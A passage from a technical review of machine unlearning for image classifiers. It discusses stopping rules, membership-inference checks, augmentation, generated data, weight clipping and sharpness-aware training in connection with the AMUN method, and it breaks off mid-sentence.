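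Some other unlearning methods have stopping rules that need no retrained model, but these rules do not measure how close the model is to one:

- For speech recognition, *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) stops when the word error rate on the forgotten recordings reaches 75%. The rate typically stays fairly stable at first and then jumps, often passing from 60% to 80% within one epoch. The exact threshold therefore matters little, but an operator who wanted a value in between would have to check more than once per epoch.
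- *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a rule with a drift tolerance and a maximum number of steps. It treats comparison with a retrained model as an optional diagnostic.
- *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) compares the loss gradients on the retain set and the forget set, g_r and g_f. When their inner product is positive, its stopping condition simplifies to ‖g_f‖ · sin φ < Q/R, where φ is the angle between the gradients, Q is the required forget quality and R is another constant. Training stops when too little of the forget gradient is perpendicular to the retain gradient, which means that further forgetting would conflict with retention.

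### AMUN's training schedule

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues followed earlier work and fine-tuned for ten epochs with every unlearning method. They searched learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 on the separate tuning subset, which was the same size as the forget set, with the option of cutting the rate tenfold after every step or every five steps.

The search varies the amount of training even though the number of epochs is fixed. If a step here means an epoch and the starting rate is η, the rates over ten epochs add up to 10η without cuts, 5.5η with a tenfold cut every five epochs, and 1.11η with a tenfold cut every epoch. In the last case, nearly all of the change to the weights is likely to happen in the first epoch. The learning rate and schedule can therefore have much of the same effect as early stopping.

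An operator who tunes the settings by their average gap also needs a separate retrained model for the tuning subset. This extra training makes sense only if the same settings work for many later requests.

No published experiment appears to vary only the number of AMUN epochs while measuring the remaining trace of the forgotten data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues plotted only test accuracy for their 20-epoch runs, and their theorem covers just a single update.

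### Signals an operator can use

Memorising the stored copies lowers the training loss, so the operator needs other signals to decide when to stop. Three are useful, but no published work has tested them together as a stopping rule for AMUN.

**Comparing confidence on the forget set with confidence on held-out data** is the most direct way to detect a remaining trace. Checking 5,000 forget images and 5,000 held-out images takes 10,000 passes through the network, compared with 55,000 for an epoch of AMUN, and needs no gradients. The held-out images must come from the same source as the forget images and must not have been used in training. Images from the retain set would not work because the model is already more confident on them.

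The comparison can mislead. The averages can match even when the model has forgotten some images too little and others too much, so the operator should compare the whole distributions. A ruined model can also pass the comparison, as the one produced by gradient ascent did.

Small forget sets also make the AUC less precise. When an AUC is near 50%, its standard error is about √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)) for m forgotten and n unseen images. With 5,000 of each, this is 0.6 percentage points. With 20 forgotten and 5,000 unseen images, it is 6.5 points, almost half of the 14 points that separate a full trace from none in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

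A stronger membership attack would detect more but needs far more compute. Training RMIA's 128 extra models for 200 epochs each would take 640 million passes, about 71 times as many as retraining once. An operator could reuse these models for later requests, but training them for a single request takes too much compute.

**Loss on newly made adversarial examples.** Before fine-tuning, the operator can attack the original model again from different random starting points and set these new copies aside. If the loss keeps falling on the stored copies but rises on the unused ones, the model is probably memorising. Making 500 unused copies with 50-step PGD takes 25,000 gradient computations per radius, and each later check takes 500 forward passes.

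The operator should make these copies by attacking the original model. An attack on the current model would find images that it already misclassifies, so its loss on those wrong labels would tend to be low whatever it had memorised. Unused copies can also hide memorisation if they lie too close to the stored ones. A low loss on the unused copies does not mean that the model has forgotten the right amount, since it may have lost too much confidence on the original images.

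Measuring **test accuracy** takes one pass per held-out image, and these passes can be shared with the confidence check. Setting a minimum guards well against general damage, but high accuracy is weak evidence that the trace is gone. When SalUn forgot a tenth of CIFAR-10 without the retain set, its test accuracy was 94.47%, slightly above the retrained models' 94.33%, but its forget-test AUC was 61.09%, so most of the trace remained.

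### A run in which the signals disagree

The numbers in this table are invented. An operator fine-tunes for ten epochs and saves a checkpoint every two epochs. Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the correct class. Before starting, the operator decides to reject any checkpoint with test accuracy below 93%.

| Epoch | Loss on stored copies | Loss on unused copies | Confidence on forget set | Confidence on held-out data | Test accuracy |
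|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 99.8% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 97.2% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 93.1% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 95.2% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 97.1% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

The loss on the stored copies is lowest at epoch 10, which also has the highest test accuracy among the fine-tuned checkpoints. The loss on the unused copies is lowest at epoch 4. The difference in confidence between the forget set and the held-out data is smallest at epoch 6, where it is 0.4 percentage points.

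Epoch 6 is the best choice. Of these signals, the confidence difference is the closest to the aim of unlearning, and it is still 2.0 points at epoch 4. Between epochs 4 and 6, the loss on unused copies rises by only 0.02, and test accuracy at epoch 6 is above the limit. By epoch 10, the confidence difference has grown back to 4.0 points, about two-thirds of its original 6.2, even though the training loss is almost zero.

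The unused copies help explain why a trace remains. The confidence difference is similar at epochs 2 and 10, but at epoch 2 the losses on stored and unused copies are close, which suggests that the model needs more training. At epoch 10 the loss is 0.02 on stored copies and 0.66 on unused ones, a sign that the model has memorised the stored copies. The operator should then confirm the choice of checkpoint with a membership attack on held-out images that were not used to choose it, and delete the other checkpoints, since they may still contain the trace.

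## Adding retained, augmented and generated data

Early stopping limits how long a model can fit the adversarial set. Adding other training data discourages changes that help on the adversarial copies but hurt on other images, because these changes can raise the total loss. In AMUN, this data comes from the retain set and the forget set. Work on adversarial training suggests also using altered versions of the training images and images from a generative model.

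### What retained images can prevent

Suppose a change to the weights would lower the loss on one adversarial copy by 0.5 but raise the loss on each retained image by 0.1. When AMUN forgets a tenth of CIFAR-10, there are nine retained images per copy, so the change would raise the total loss by 0.4 and training would tend not to make it. When AMUN forgets half of CIFAR-10, there is only one retained image per copy. The same change would then lower the total loss by 0.4, and training would tend to make it. Retained images therefore protect the model less as the forget set grows.

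Retained images do not directly prevent a change that affects only a tiny region around the copy, such as memorising the perturbations, because the loss on retained images stays the same. They may still help indirectly. The same weights process every image, so it may be hard to make the network much steeper near one image without changing its outputs on others.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested unlearning when the operator has only the forget set. The table shows their results in percent and the gap in percentage points. SalUn's mask restricts which weights can change.

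| Share forgotten | Method, without the retain set | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget-test AUC | Reported average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AMUN | 94.28 | 97.47 | 91.67 | 52.24 | 1.94 |
| 10% | AMUN with SalUn's mask | 94.19 | 97.71 | 91.79 | 51.93 | 1.77 |
| 10% | SalUn | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.47 | 61.09 | 4.11 |
| 10% | Random wrong labels | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.45 | 61.85 | 4.31 |
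| 50% | AMUN | 92.77 | 95.66 | 89.43 | 52.60 | 2.51 |
| 50% | AMUN with SalUn's mask | 91.90 | 96.59 | 89.98 | 52.32 | 2.00 |
| 50% | SalUn | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.59 | 62.45 | 4.40 |
| 50% | Random wrong labels | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.57 | 61.99 | 4.29 |

AMUN's gaps were 0.62 and (after correction) 0.57 with the retain set, and are three to four times as large without it. When AMUN forgets a tenth of the data without the retain set, retain accuracy, test accuracy and the AUC are each about two points further from the retrained model's values.

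The other methods left most of the trace in place. With a tenth of the data to forget, a model before unlearning would have a gap of about 5, because it would classify the whole forget set correctly and have an AUC of about 64%. SalUn and random labels improve on that by less than a point. This is probably because, without retained images, settings strong enough to remove the trace also ruin the model, as happened with gradient ascent, so a search for the lowest gap picks settings that barely change the model.

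Training on retained images also removes part of the trace. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with no adversarial copies, brought the AUC down to 52.08%, about the same as AMUN without the retain set. AMUN with the retain set reached 50.18%. Adding the retain set had a larger effect on the FGSM variant, whose adversarial copies are more distant, lowering its AUC by about six points.

This is the best evidence that retained data limits memorisation in AMUN, but the two settings differ in other ways, including the number of updates. At a batch size of 128, ten epochs take about 4,300 updates with the retain set and 780 without it. A fairer test would give both settings the same number.

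SalUn's mask lowers AMUN's gap only when the retain set is unavailable. When AMUN had the retain set and had to forget a tenth of the training data, the mask slightly raised the gap, from 0.62 to 0.68. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that the retained images already regularise the model enough.

### Why the forget images stay in the mixture

When AMUN forgets a tenth of the data, the forget images and their adversarial copies each make up 9% of the fine-tuning mixture. When it forgets half the data, each makes up a third. Without the retain set, the mixture is half forget images and half adversarial copies.

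The originals are included to stop the copies from making the model misclassify the forget images. In the earlier two-class example, training on both images gave 97% confidence in each one's label. Without the original, the model can keep lowering the copy's loss by raising its confidence in B. The steepness limit in that example lets the log-odds differ by at most 7.1 between the two images, so once the log-odds of B on the copy pass 7.1, the model must also classify the original as B, which a retrained model usually would not do.

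The 20-epoch accuracy tests support keeping the originals. Fine-tuning on the forget images and their copies lowered test accuracy slightly, compared with a control run that used each forget image twice. Fine-tuning on the copies alone lowered it more.

The two exceptions mentioned earlier are distant copies and very large forget sets. With distant copies, leaving the original out at least stops fine-tuning from reinforcing its label. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues do not explain the exception for very large forget sets. When the retain set is available, the retained images may be enough to keep the forgotten ones correctly classified, as they are for a retrained model. That does not explain why leaving the originals out also helped without the retain set, when the mixture contained no correct labels.

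### Augmentation and weight averaging in adversarial training

Augmentation trains a model on altered versions of its images, much as paraphrased prompts vary the training text of a language model. Besides cutout, which blanks out a patch, and mixup, which blends two images, two other methods are common for small images:

- Pad and crop adds a border of four pixels on each side and cuts out a random window of the original size. A 32 by 32 image has 81 possible windows.
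- CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels by area. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 39% of a CIFAR-10 image, so a ship with a patch of dog gets the label 61% ship and 39% dog.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) examines why augmentation beats early stopping only when combined with weight averaging. It updates the augmentation half of their earlier paper.

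Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights θ′, and after each training step updates it as

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ,

where θ is the current set of weights. Training continues on θ, and only the evaluation uses θ′. With their setting of τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs in their experiments.

The researchers expected averaging to help most when the network keeps its robust accuracy (its accuracy on attacked test images) through the later stages of training. The average then combines networks that all perform well but make different mistakes. They trained a wide residual network with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and attacked it at a radius of 8/255. The CutMix figure without averaging follows from a gain they report for a pair of networks.

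| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | Robust accuracy with averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 points |
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 points |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.50% | 5.0 points |

Averaging added less than a point with pad and crop, where the network showed robust overfitting, and five points with CutMix, where it did not. This fits the hypothesis, but the first row does not. The network trained without augmentation should overfit the most, yet it gained the most from averaging, so averaging must also help for some other reason.

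Other results support the idea that averaging combines models that make different mistakes. Three checkpoints from one CutMix run had similar robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. With CutMix, averaging over more updates always helped. With pad and crop, the best τ was 0.9925, which covers only about 130 updates, because a longer average includes too many overfitted networks.

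Mixup raised robust accuracy by only 0.91 points over pad and crop when both used averaging. It worked best when most blends stayed close to one of the two originals, while cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine local detail, whereas patching leaves it intact in the rest of the image.

The effect of CutMix also depends on the size of the network. On the largest network tested, it raised robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07% and also improved accuracy on clean images. On a ResNet-18, the network used in most of the AMUN experiments, it raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. A small network may lack the capacity to also fit heavily altered images.

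### Generated images

In their earlier paper, Rebuffi and colleagues argue that augmented images stay too close to their originals to add much variety. They made 10,000 images with each of mixup, cutout and CutMix, then looked for the CIFAR-10 image most similar to each one. If augmentation gave the network something new, the closest match would be a test image about as often as a training image. The augmented images were closer to training images, while the closest matches for additional real photographs came from both sets.

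They then generated new images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. It had learned only from CIFAR-10's training set. Adding these images raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, or 64.20% when combined with CutMix. The best earlier results were 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with extra real images. The generated images alone therefore gave about three-quarters of the benefit of real ones.

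Later work used far more generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares the following results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide residual network (WRN-34-10) | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | Wide residual network (WRN-28-10) | 91.43% | 63.96% |
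| 20 million | Wide residual network (WRN-28-10) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | Wide residual network (WRN-70-16) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 94.35% | 71.31% |

The images account for only part of the improvement, because the networks also differ and the two runs with the same network lasted 800 and 2,400 epochs. Fifty million images is a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, so each additional point takes much more data and computation.

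The last row is a result from 2025, which Huang and colleagues improved to 72.03% by also training the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's. They question whether image quality is the main reason generated data helps, since generated images are easier to classify than real ones. That would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that hard training images cause much of the robust overfitting.

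An older model still has higher robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 and listed on RobustBench, a public ranking. The most robust one correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of clean images. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

### Augmentation in unlearning

Unlearning aims to match a retrained model, whereas in adversarial training higher robust accuracy is always better. Stronger augmentation can therefore take an unlearned model further from its target.

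*Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (Falcao and Cordeiro, 2025) tested six augmentation schemes with three unlearning methods on a ResNet-18. The best scheme overall added TrivialAugment, which makes simple random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, to the usual cropping and flipping. The table gives average gaps in percentage points, recomputed from the differences the paper lists for each measure. The fourth value in each average comes from an older membership attack. Each cell shows the result for cropping and flipping alone, then the result with TrivialAugment added.

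| Data and share forgotten | SalUn | Random labels | Fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.22 → 2.15 | 1.82 → 3.65 | 3.42 → 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 2.85 → 2.90 | 2.95 → 4.25 | 5.77 → 3.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 19.20 → 7.81 | 22.68 → 11.49 | 15.62 → 10.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 18.61 → 11.32 | 21.96 → 14.02 | 21.68 → 14.02 |

TrivialAugment helped every method on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it clearly helped only plain fine-tuning. For SalUn on CIFAR-100, the recomputed reductions are 59% and 39%, larger than the 40.12% and 18.61% that the paper states. (The second of these is the same number as SalUn's gap before augmentation, so it may be a slip.)

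The error rates on the forget set help explain the difference. With a tenth of CIFAR-100 forgotten, the retrained model misclassified 25% of the forget set. Random labels raised the error to 66%, which is far too much forgetting, and fine-tuning left it at only 3%. With TrivialAugment, the figures were 23% for retraining, 35% for random labels and 10% for fine-tuning, so both methods came closer to the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, random labels already almost matched the retrained model's error on the forget set, and TrivialAugment mainly lowered accuracy on the retain set, from 98.01% to 95.75%.

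Falcao and Cordeiro used the same augmentation to train the original, retrained and unlearned models, so these results do not show that an operator should add augmentation when a deletion request arrives. Some of the benefit probably comes from the original model having memorised less before unlearning began. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to start from one original model and change the augmentation only during unlearning.

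### Mixing forgotten and retained images

Some unlearning methods create new training inputs from the forget set. In *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning*, Peng, Tang and Yang (2025) mix each forget image with a retained one to prevent catastrophic forgetting, which they think is worst in the region between the two groups. For example, if a model has to forget cats and remember dogs, training on known dogs may not preserve its ability to recognise an unseen dog that looks somewhat like a cat.

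Peng and colleagues' method, MixUnlearn, trains a small generator network to choose how much of each image to use at each point in a mixture. The generator learns to produce mixtures that make the model predict the forgotten label and not the retained one. The model is then trained to do the opposite. They expect ordinary mixup to be too easy for this purpose because it follows a fixed rule.

For one pair with equal shares of each image and a temperature of one, the model's loss on the mixture simplifies to

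L = ½ · S(output, retained label) − ½ · S(output, forgotten label),

where S is one minus the cosine similarity. If the model answers "dog" with certainty on a cat-dog mixture, the loss is −0.5. If it answers "cat", the loss is 0.5, and if it is undecided, the loss is 0. Because S stays between 0 and 1 here, the loss cannot grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent.

The loss still does not train the model to match a retrained one. A second term, computed on the unmixed images, pushes the model away from the correct label of each forget image. When the forget set is a random sample, a retrained model gets most of those labels right, so this training also needs a stopping point. The two parts of the simplified loss also cancel when both images have the same label, leaving no training signal.

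Peng and colleagues describe three earlier uses of altered data. UNSIR trains the model on artificial noise that raises the classification loss, but can only remove whole classes. GLI adds noise to retained images and trains the model to keep its accuracy on them. DSMixup mixes shards of data to speed up retraining in SISA. None of these methods uses altered data to stop a model from memorising adversarial copies.

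### Using these methods with AMUN

No published experiment appears to test stronger augmentation, weight averaging or generated images with AMUN. Each would need some adjustment.

Augmenting an adversarial copy, for example by shifting it a few pixels, could stop the model from classifying it as B. Training on the label B would then require a larger change to the model, as it probably did with copies made on another model. The operator could apply the same crop to the original and its copy, which keeps the pair close together, and use only pairs where the model still classifies the copy as B. Checking this takes one forward pass per copy, far less compute than a new attack.

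A diffusion model trained on all of the original data has also learned from the forget set, so training the classifier on its generated images could reintroduce some of what the classifier is supposed to forget. To avoid this, the operator would have to train the generator on the retain set alone or on unrelated data. Retraining a generator for each unlearning request could easily take more computation than retraining the classifier.

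Weight averaging can preserve the trace because fine-tuning starts from the original model. Suppose the average also starts there, with τ = 0.999. After AMUN's 780 updates without the retain set, the original weights still make up 0.999⁷⁸⁰, or 46%, of the average. After 4,300 updates with the retain set, they make up only 1.4%. A shorter average with τ = 0.99 would reduce their share to 0.04% after 780 updates, but it would also combine fewer versions of the model.

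## Constraining the weights and smoothing the model

Retained images do little to stop a model's output from changing very steeply in the tiny region around an adversarial copy, but constraints on the model itself can affect its output there. An operator can freeze some of the weights, limit how fast the output changes with the input, look for weights that can be changed slightly with little harm, or train the model to give less certain answers. Researchers have tested AMUN with only the first two methods.

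### Freezing the less relevant weights

SalUn's mask selects the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set:

m = 1( |∇_θ L(θₒ; forget set)| ≥ γ ).

The mask is 1 for each weight whose gradient has an absolute value of at least γ, and 0 for the rest. Fine-tuning then multiplies every update by the mask, so weights with a mask value of 0 don't change. If three weights have gradients of 0.002, −0.05 and 0.01, and γ is 0.01, only the last two can change.

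Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that adding this mask to AMUN lowered the average gap only when unlearning without the retain set. In that setting, the gap fell from 1.94 to 1.77 with a tenth of the data forgotten and from 2.51 to 2.00 with half forgotten. With the retain set and half of the data forgotten, the gap recomputed from the accuracies and AUCs rose from 0.57 to 0.66.

The larger improvement came mostly from preserved accuracy. With half the data forgotten, the mask raised retain accuracy by 0.93 points and test accuracy by 0.55, but lowered the forget-test AUC by only 0.28 points, which is within the spread between runs.

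This is unsurprising, since the mask leaves trainable exactly the weights that most influence the forget images. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so even a tenth of them is over a million, probably enough to memorise 5,000 copies. The mask can also freeze weights that matter, because SalUn sums the gradients of the forget images before taking the absolute value, and gradients with opposite signs can cancel.

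### Limiting how steeply the output can change

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can stretch a change in that input by at most the largest singular value of W, written σ(W):

‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ σ(W) · ‖x − x′‖.

When layers follow one another and the functions between them never stretch a change, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' σ values. Ten layers with σ = 1.5 could therefore stretch a change by a factor of about 58 (1.5¹⁰), while ten layers with σ = 1 could not stretch it at all.

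Clipping lowers any singular value above a chosen limit to that limit. Suppose a layer triples changes to its input in one direction and halves them in another. After clipping with a limit of 1, the layer would keep changes in the first direction at their original size and still halve those in the second. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny developed FastClip, which clips singular values layer by layer. For the AMUN experiments, the researchers limited the singular values of every convolutional and fully connected layer of a ResNet-18 to 1.

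Even when each layer is clipped to a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole network can have a larger one. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, so a block of clipped layers can still double a change in its input. A ResNet-18 has eight blocks, which together can amplify a change by a factor of up to 256. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, can amplify it further.

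By the earlier argument, a model can fit both the original and its copy with a margin of at most Kd/2. Lowering the steepness K reduces this limit if d is fixed, but a larger perturbation is then needed to make the model err. If the log-odds of A on the original are a₀ and fall evenly at rate K, the model's answer changes at a distance of d = a₀/K, so the limit is a₀/2 whatever the value of K. Smoothness therefore makes memorising harder through this margin only if it lowers the model's initial confidence, or if the operator keeps clipping during fine-tuning so that K cannot rise.

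Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that over 97% of the adversarial copies lay farther from their originals on the clipped models. The caption of their plot implies the reverse, probably by mistake. The table shows how AMUN performed on these models. The last column gives the attack's AUC for telling retained images from forgotten ones. All values are percentages.

| Share forgotten | Model | Test accuracy | Forget-test AUC | Retain-forget AUC |
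|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained | 89.01 | 49.95 | 54.08 |
| 10% | AMUN with the retain set | 86.94 | 49.12 | 53.60 |
| 10% | AMUN without it | 87.55 | 49.55 | 54.01 |
| 50% | Retrained | 85.76 | 50.19 | 55.61 |
| 50% | AMUN with the retain set | 87.38 | 49.41 | 54.22 |
| 50% | AMUN without it | 87.39 | 49.64 | 53.23 |

AMUN without the retain set left a forget-test AUC of 52.24% on ordinary models and 49.55% on clipped ones. Clipped models leak much less about membership even before unlearning, when the leakage is about 4 points of AUC, compared with about 14 on ordinary models. If AMUN had removed the same share of the leakage from clipped models as from ordinary ones, their AUC would have been about 50.65%, so the smaller initial leakage accounts for more than half of the improvement.

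Clipping also lowers the retrained models' test accuracy, by 5.3 points when a tenth of the data is forgotten and by 6.1 points when half is. The operator has to accept this loss when training the original model, before anyone has asked for a deletion.

### AMUN after adversarial training

Adversarial training also smooths a model around its training images. TRADES does so by minimising

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ),

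where f gives the model's class probabilities, KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the maximum is over perturbed images x′ near x. A larger β puts more weight on giving the same answer to both images.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied AMUN to ResNet-18 models trained with TRADES, removing a tenth of CIFAR-10.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget-test AUC |
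|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 82.33% | 94.22% | 81.72% | 50.04% |
| AMUN with the retain set | 82.65% | 94.33% | 84.99% | 47.18% |
| AMUN without it | 81.38% | 87.45% | 79.74% | 54.61% |

The retrained model's test accuracy is 12.6 points lower than an ordinary model's, a much larger drop than clipping causes. Unlearning doesn't work better either. With the retain set, AMUN lowers the AUC to 47.18%, which is below the 50% of random guessing and as useful to an attacker as 52.82%. The model is also 2.3 points less accurate on forgotten images than on unseen ones. Without the retain set, the AUC is 54.61%, which is further from 50% than the 52.24% on ordinary models.

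The paper reports average gaps of 1.02 and 3.57. The second matches the table, but the first should be 1.64.

With the retain set, test accuracy rose to more than three points above the retrained model's. Fine-tuning may have turned the network partly back into an ordinary one, which is more accurate on clean images but easier to attack. The published results do not include accuracy under attack after unlearning, which would show whether this happened. An operator who needs a resistant model should measure it, since AMUN trains the model to be more confident in its errors on attacked images.

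A smoother model could still help if its adversarial examples were more likely to fool the retrained model too, because AMUN's theorem favours examples that do. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that adversarial examples transfer more often between smoother models. That study was about ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are combined), so it doesn't show how often adversarial examples transfer from an original model to a retrained one.

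### Flat minima in adversarial training

Clipping limits how much the output changes with the image, while another group of methods limits how much the loss changes with the weights. Suppose two minima have zero loss, and the loss around them grows as 50e² and 0.5e², where e is the distance the weights move. At e = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 near the first and 0.005 near the second. The second minimum is flatter, and models at flat minima often perform better on unseen data.

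Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for flat minima by solving

min over w of max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e).

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates the worst shift e with one gradient step, e = ρ · g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient at w. It then computes a second gradient at w + e and uses it to update the original weights.

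For example, let L = 5w₁² + 0.5w₂², with weights (0.3, 4), a radius ρ of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient is (10w₁, w₂) = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the shift is (0.3, 0.4). At the shifted point (0.6, 4.4), the gradient is (6, 4.4). Ordinary gradient descent would move the weights to (0.15, 3.8), while SAM moves them to (0, 3.78). The shift doubles the gradient in the steep direction and increases it by only a tenth in the flat one, so SAM corrects steep directions more strongly.

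Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies the same idea to adversarial training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) states the problem as

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ᵢ of L(w + v, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in each layer l.

Each update first attacks the images with PGD, then shifts the weights to raise the loss on the whole attacked batch. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, takes the step and removes the shift. Each layer's shift is limited to a fraction γ of the norm of its weights, because many networks give the same outputs if one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold. For a layer with the weights (0.3, 4), the paper's usual γ of 0.005 allows a shift of about 0.02.

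The table shows accuracy under a per-pixel attack for ResNet-18 networks, at the best checkpoint and at the end of 200 epochs.

| Data | Best, without AWP | Final, without AWP | Best, with AWP | Final, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |

(The best CIFAR-10 result with AWP comes from a separate comparison with γ = 0.005. The other AWP results use 0.01.)

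On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) almost removes the decline in robust accuracy after the best checkpoint, and also improves the best checkpoint. AWP adds about 8% to training time. In the same comparison, L1 and L2 penalties, mixup and cutout did no better than early stopping.

The shift has to point in a direction that raises the loss. Random shifts flattened the loss only when they were at least 0.6 times the size of the weights, and shifts that large made the network hard to train. Worst-case shifts can also be too large. At γ = 0.02, the loss was flattest, but accuracy under attack fell on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar decline and suggests that the network uses up capacity resisting changes to its weights.

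A flat loss is not enough by itself to give high test accuracy under attack. In a comparison of several training methods, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest accuracy, because the network had stopped learning too soon.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also explains why earlier researchers missed the link between flatness and robust overfitting. They measured flatness on adversarial examples made once, for the unshifted weights. Once the weights were shifted, these examples no longer matched the network's errors, so the loss looked lower than it was. An operator who measures flatness on AMUN's stored copies could make the same mistake.

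### Why flatness might limit memorising

The following argument is not from these papers. In a fully connected first layer with weights W, adding V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² gives

(W + V)x = W(x + δ),

so this shift in the weights has the same effect on x as changing the image by δ. Relative to W, its size is at most ‖δ‖/‖x‖. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so a change of 0.1, the distance between original and copy in the two-class example, needs a relative shift of at most 0.0036. This is within the 0.005 that AWP commonly allows.

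A model that has memorised a copy switches between two confident answers over this short distance. A tiny shift in the weights could then make it mislabel the copy or the original, which SAM or AWP would penalise. This argument holds only roughly for image networks, because a convolutional layer uses the same few weights across the whole image, so shifting them cannot reproduce every small change to the input. The shift is also chosen for a whole batch, so it may have little effect on any single copy.

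SAM might also slow the unlearning itself. AMUN depends on the model learning wrong labels, and Foret and colleagues found that SAM resists wrong labels about as well as methods designed for that purpose.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied a related conflict in NegGrad, a method that combines gradient descent on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set:

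L = α · L(retain set) − (1 − α) · L(forget set).

Tang and Khanna analysed a small convolutional network on artificial images in which one patch shows the class and the others contain random noise specific to that image. In ordinary training, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) limits how much of this noise the network memorises. Under NegGrad, they prove that the limit still holds for retained images but fails for forgotten ones, which SAM overfits about as much as ordinary gradient descent does. SAM also learns the class pattern faster, so it needs a smaller weight α on the retain set.

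They then tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To vary the difficulty, they built forget sets with high, medium or low memorisation, which measures how much more likely a model is to classify an image correctly if it was trained on that image. The table shows the CIFAR-100 scores for unlearning with ordinary gradient descent, followed by those for unlearning with an adaptive form of SAM. SCRUB is another method that combines descent and ascent.

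| Method | High memorisation | Medium | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 78.3 → 80.8 | 83.3 → 81.5 | 83.7 → 87.1 | 81.8 → 83.1 |
| Random labels | 68.5 → 70.0 | 84.4 → 86.8 | 72.4 → 74.4 | 75.1 → 77.0 |
| SalUn | 69.9 → 73.3 | 83.1 → 92.2 | 71.7 → 88.2 | 74.9 → 84.6 |
| SCRUB | 58.4 → 50.3 | 76.1 → 73.4 | 12.7 → 97.6 | 49.1 → 73.8 |

Every average improves, but the scores on some forget sets do not. SCRUB's large gain comes entirely from the least memorised images, while its other two scores fall. The gains are smaller on ImageNet, where SalUn's average rises only from 70.6 to 71.1.

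The score also differs from the average gap in that it multiplies three factors, one each for retain, forget and test accuracy. Each factor rises when the unlearned model does "better" than the retrained one. If the retrained model classifies 60% of the forget set correctly and the unlearned model only 40%, the forget factor is 1.2, so forgetting too much raises the score.

Even by this measure, SAM's advantage comes from preserving accuracy on images outside the forget set. Tang and Khanna report that ordinary gradient descent often reaches lower accuracy on the forget set, and that NegGrad forgets less effectively with SAM. They also compared unlearned models with retrained ones by how far the correct class led the others. On average, ordinary gradient descent could match the retrained models more closely on forgotten images, while SAM matched them better on retained and test images. SAM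 did better on the worst-matched images in all three sets.

These results led Tang and Khanna to propose Sharp MinMax, which overfits to the forget set on purpose. It uses gradient sizes, as SalUn does, to split the weights into two groups. SAM trains one group on the retain set, while the other group, w_F, learns to forget by minimising

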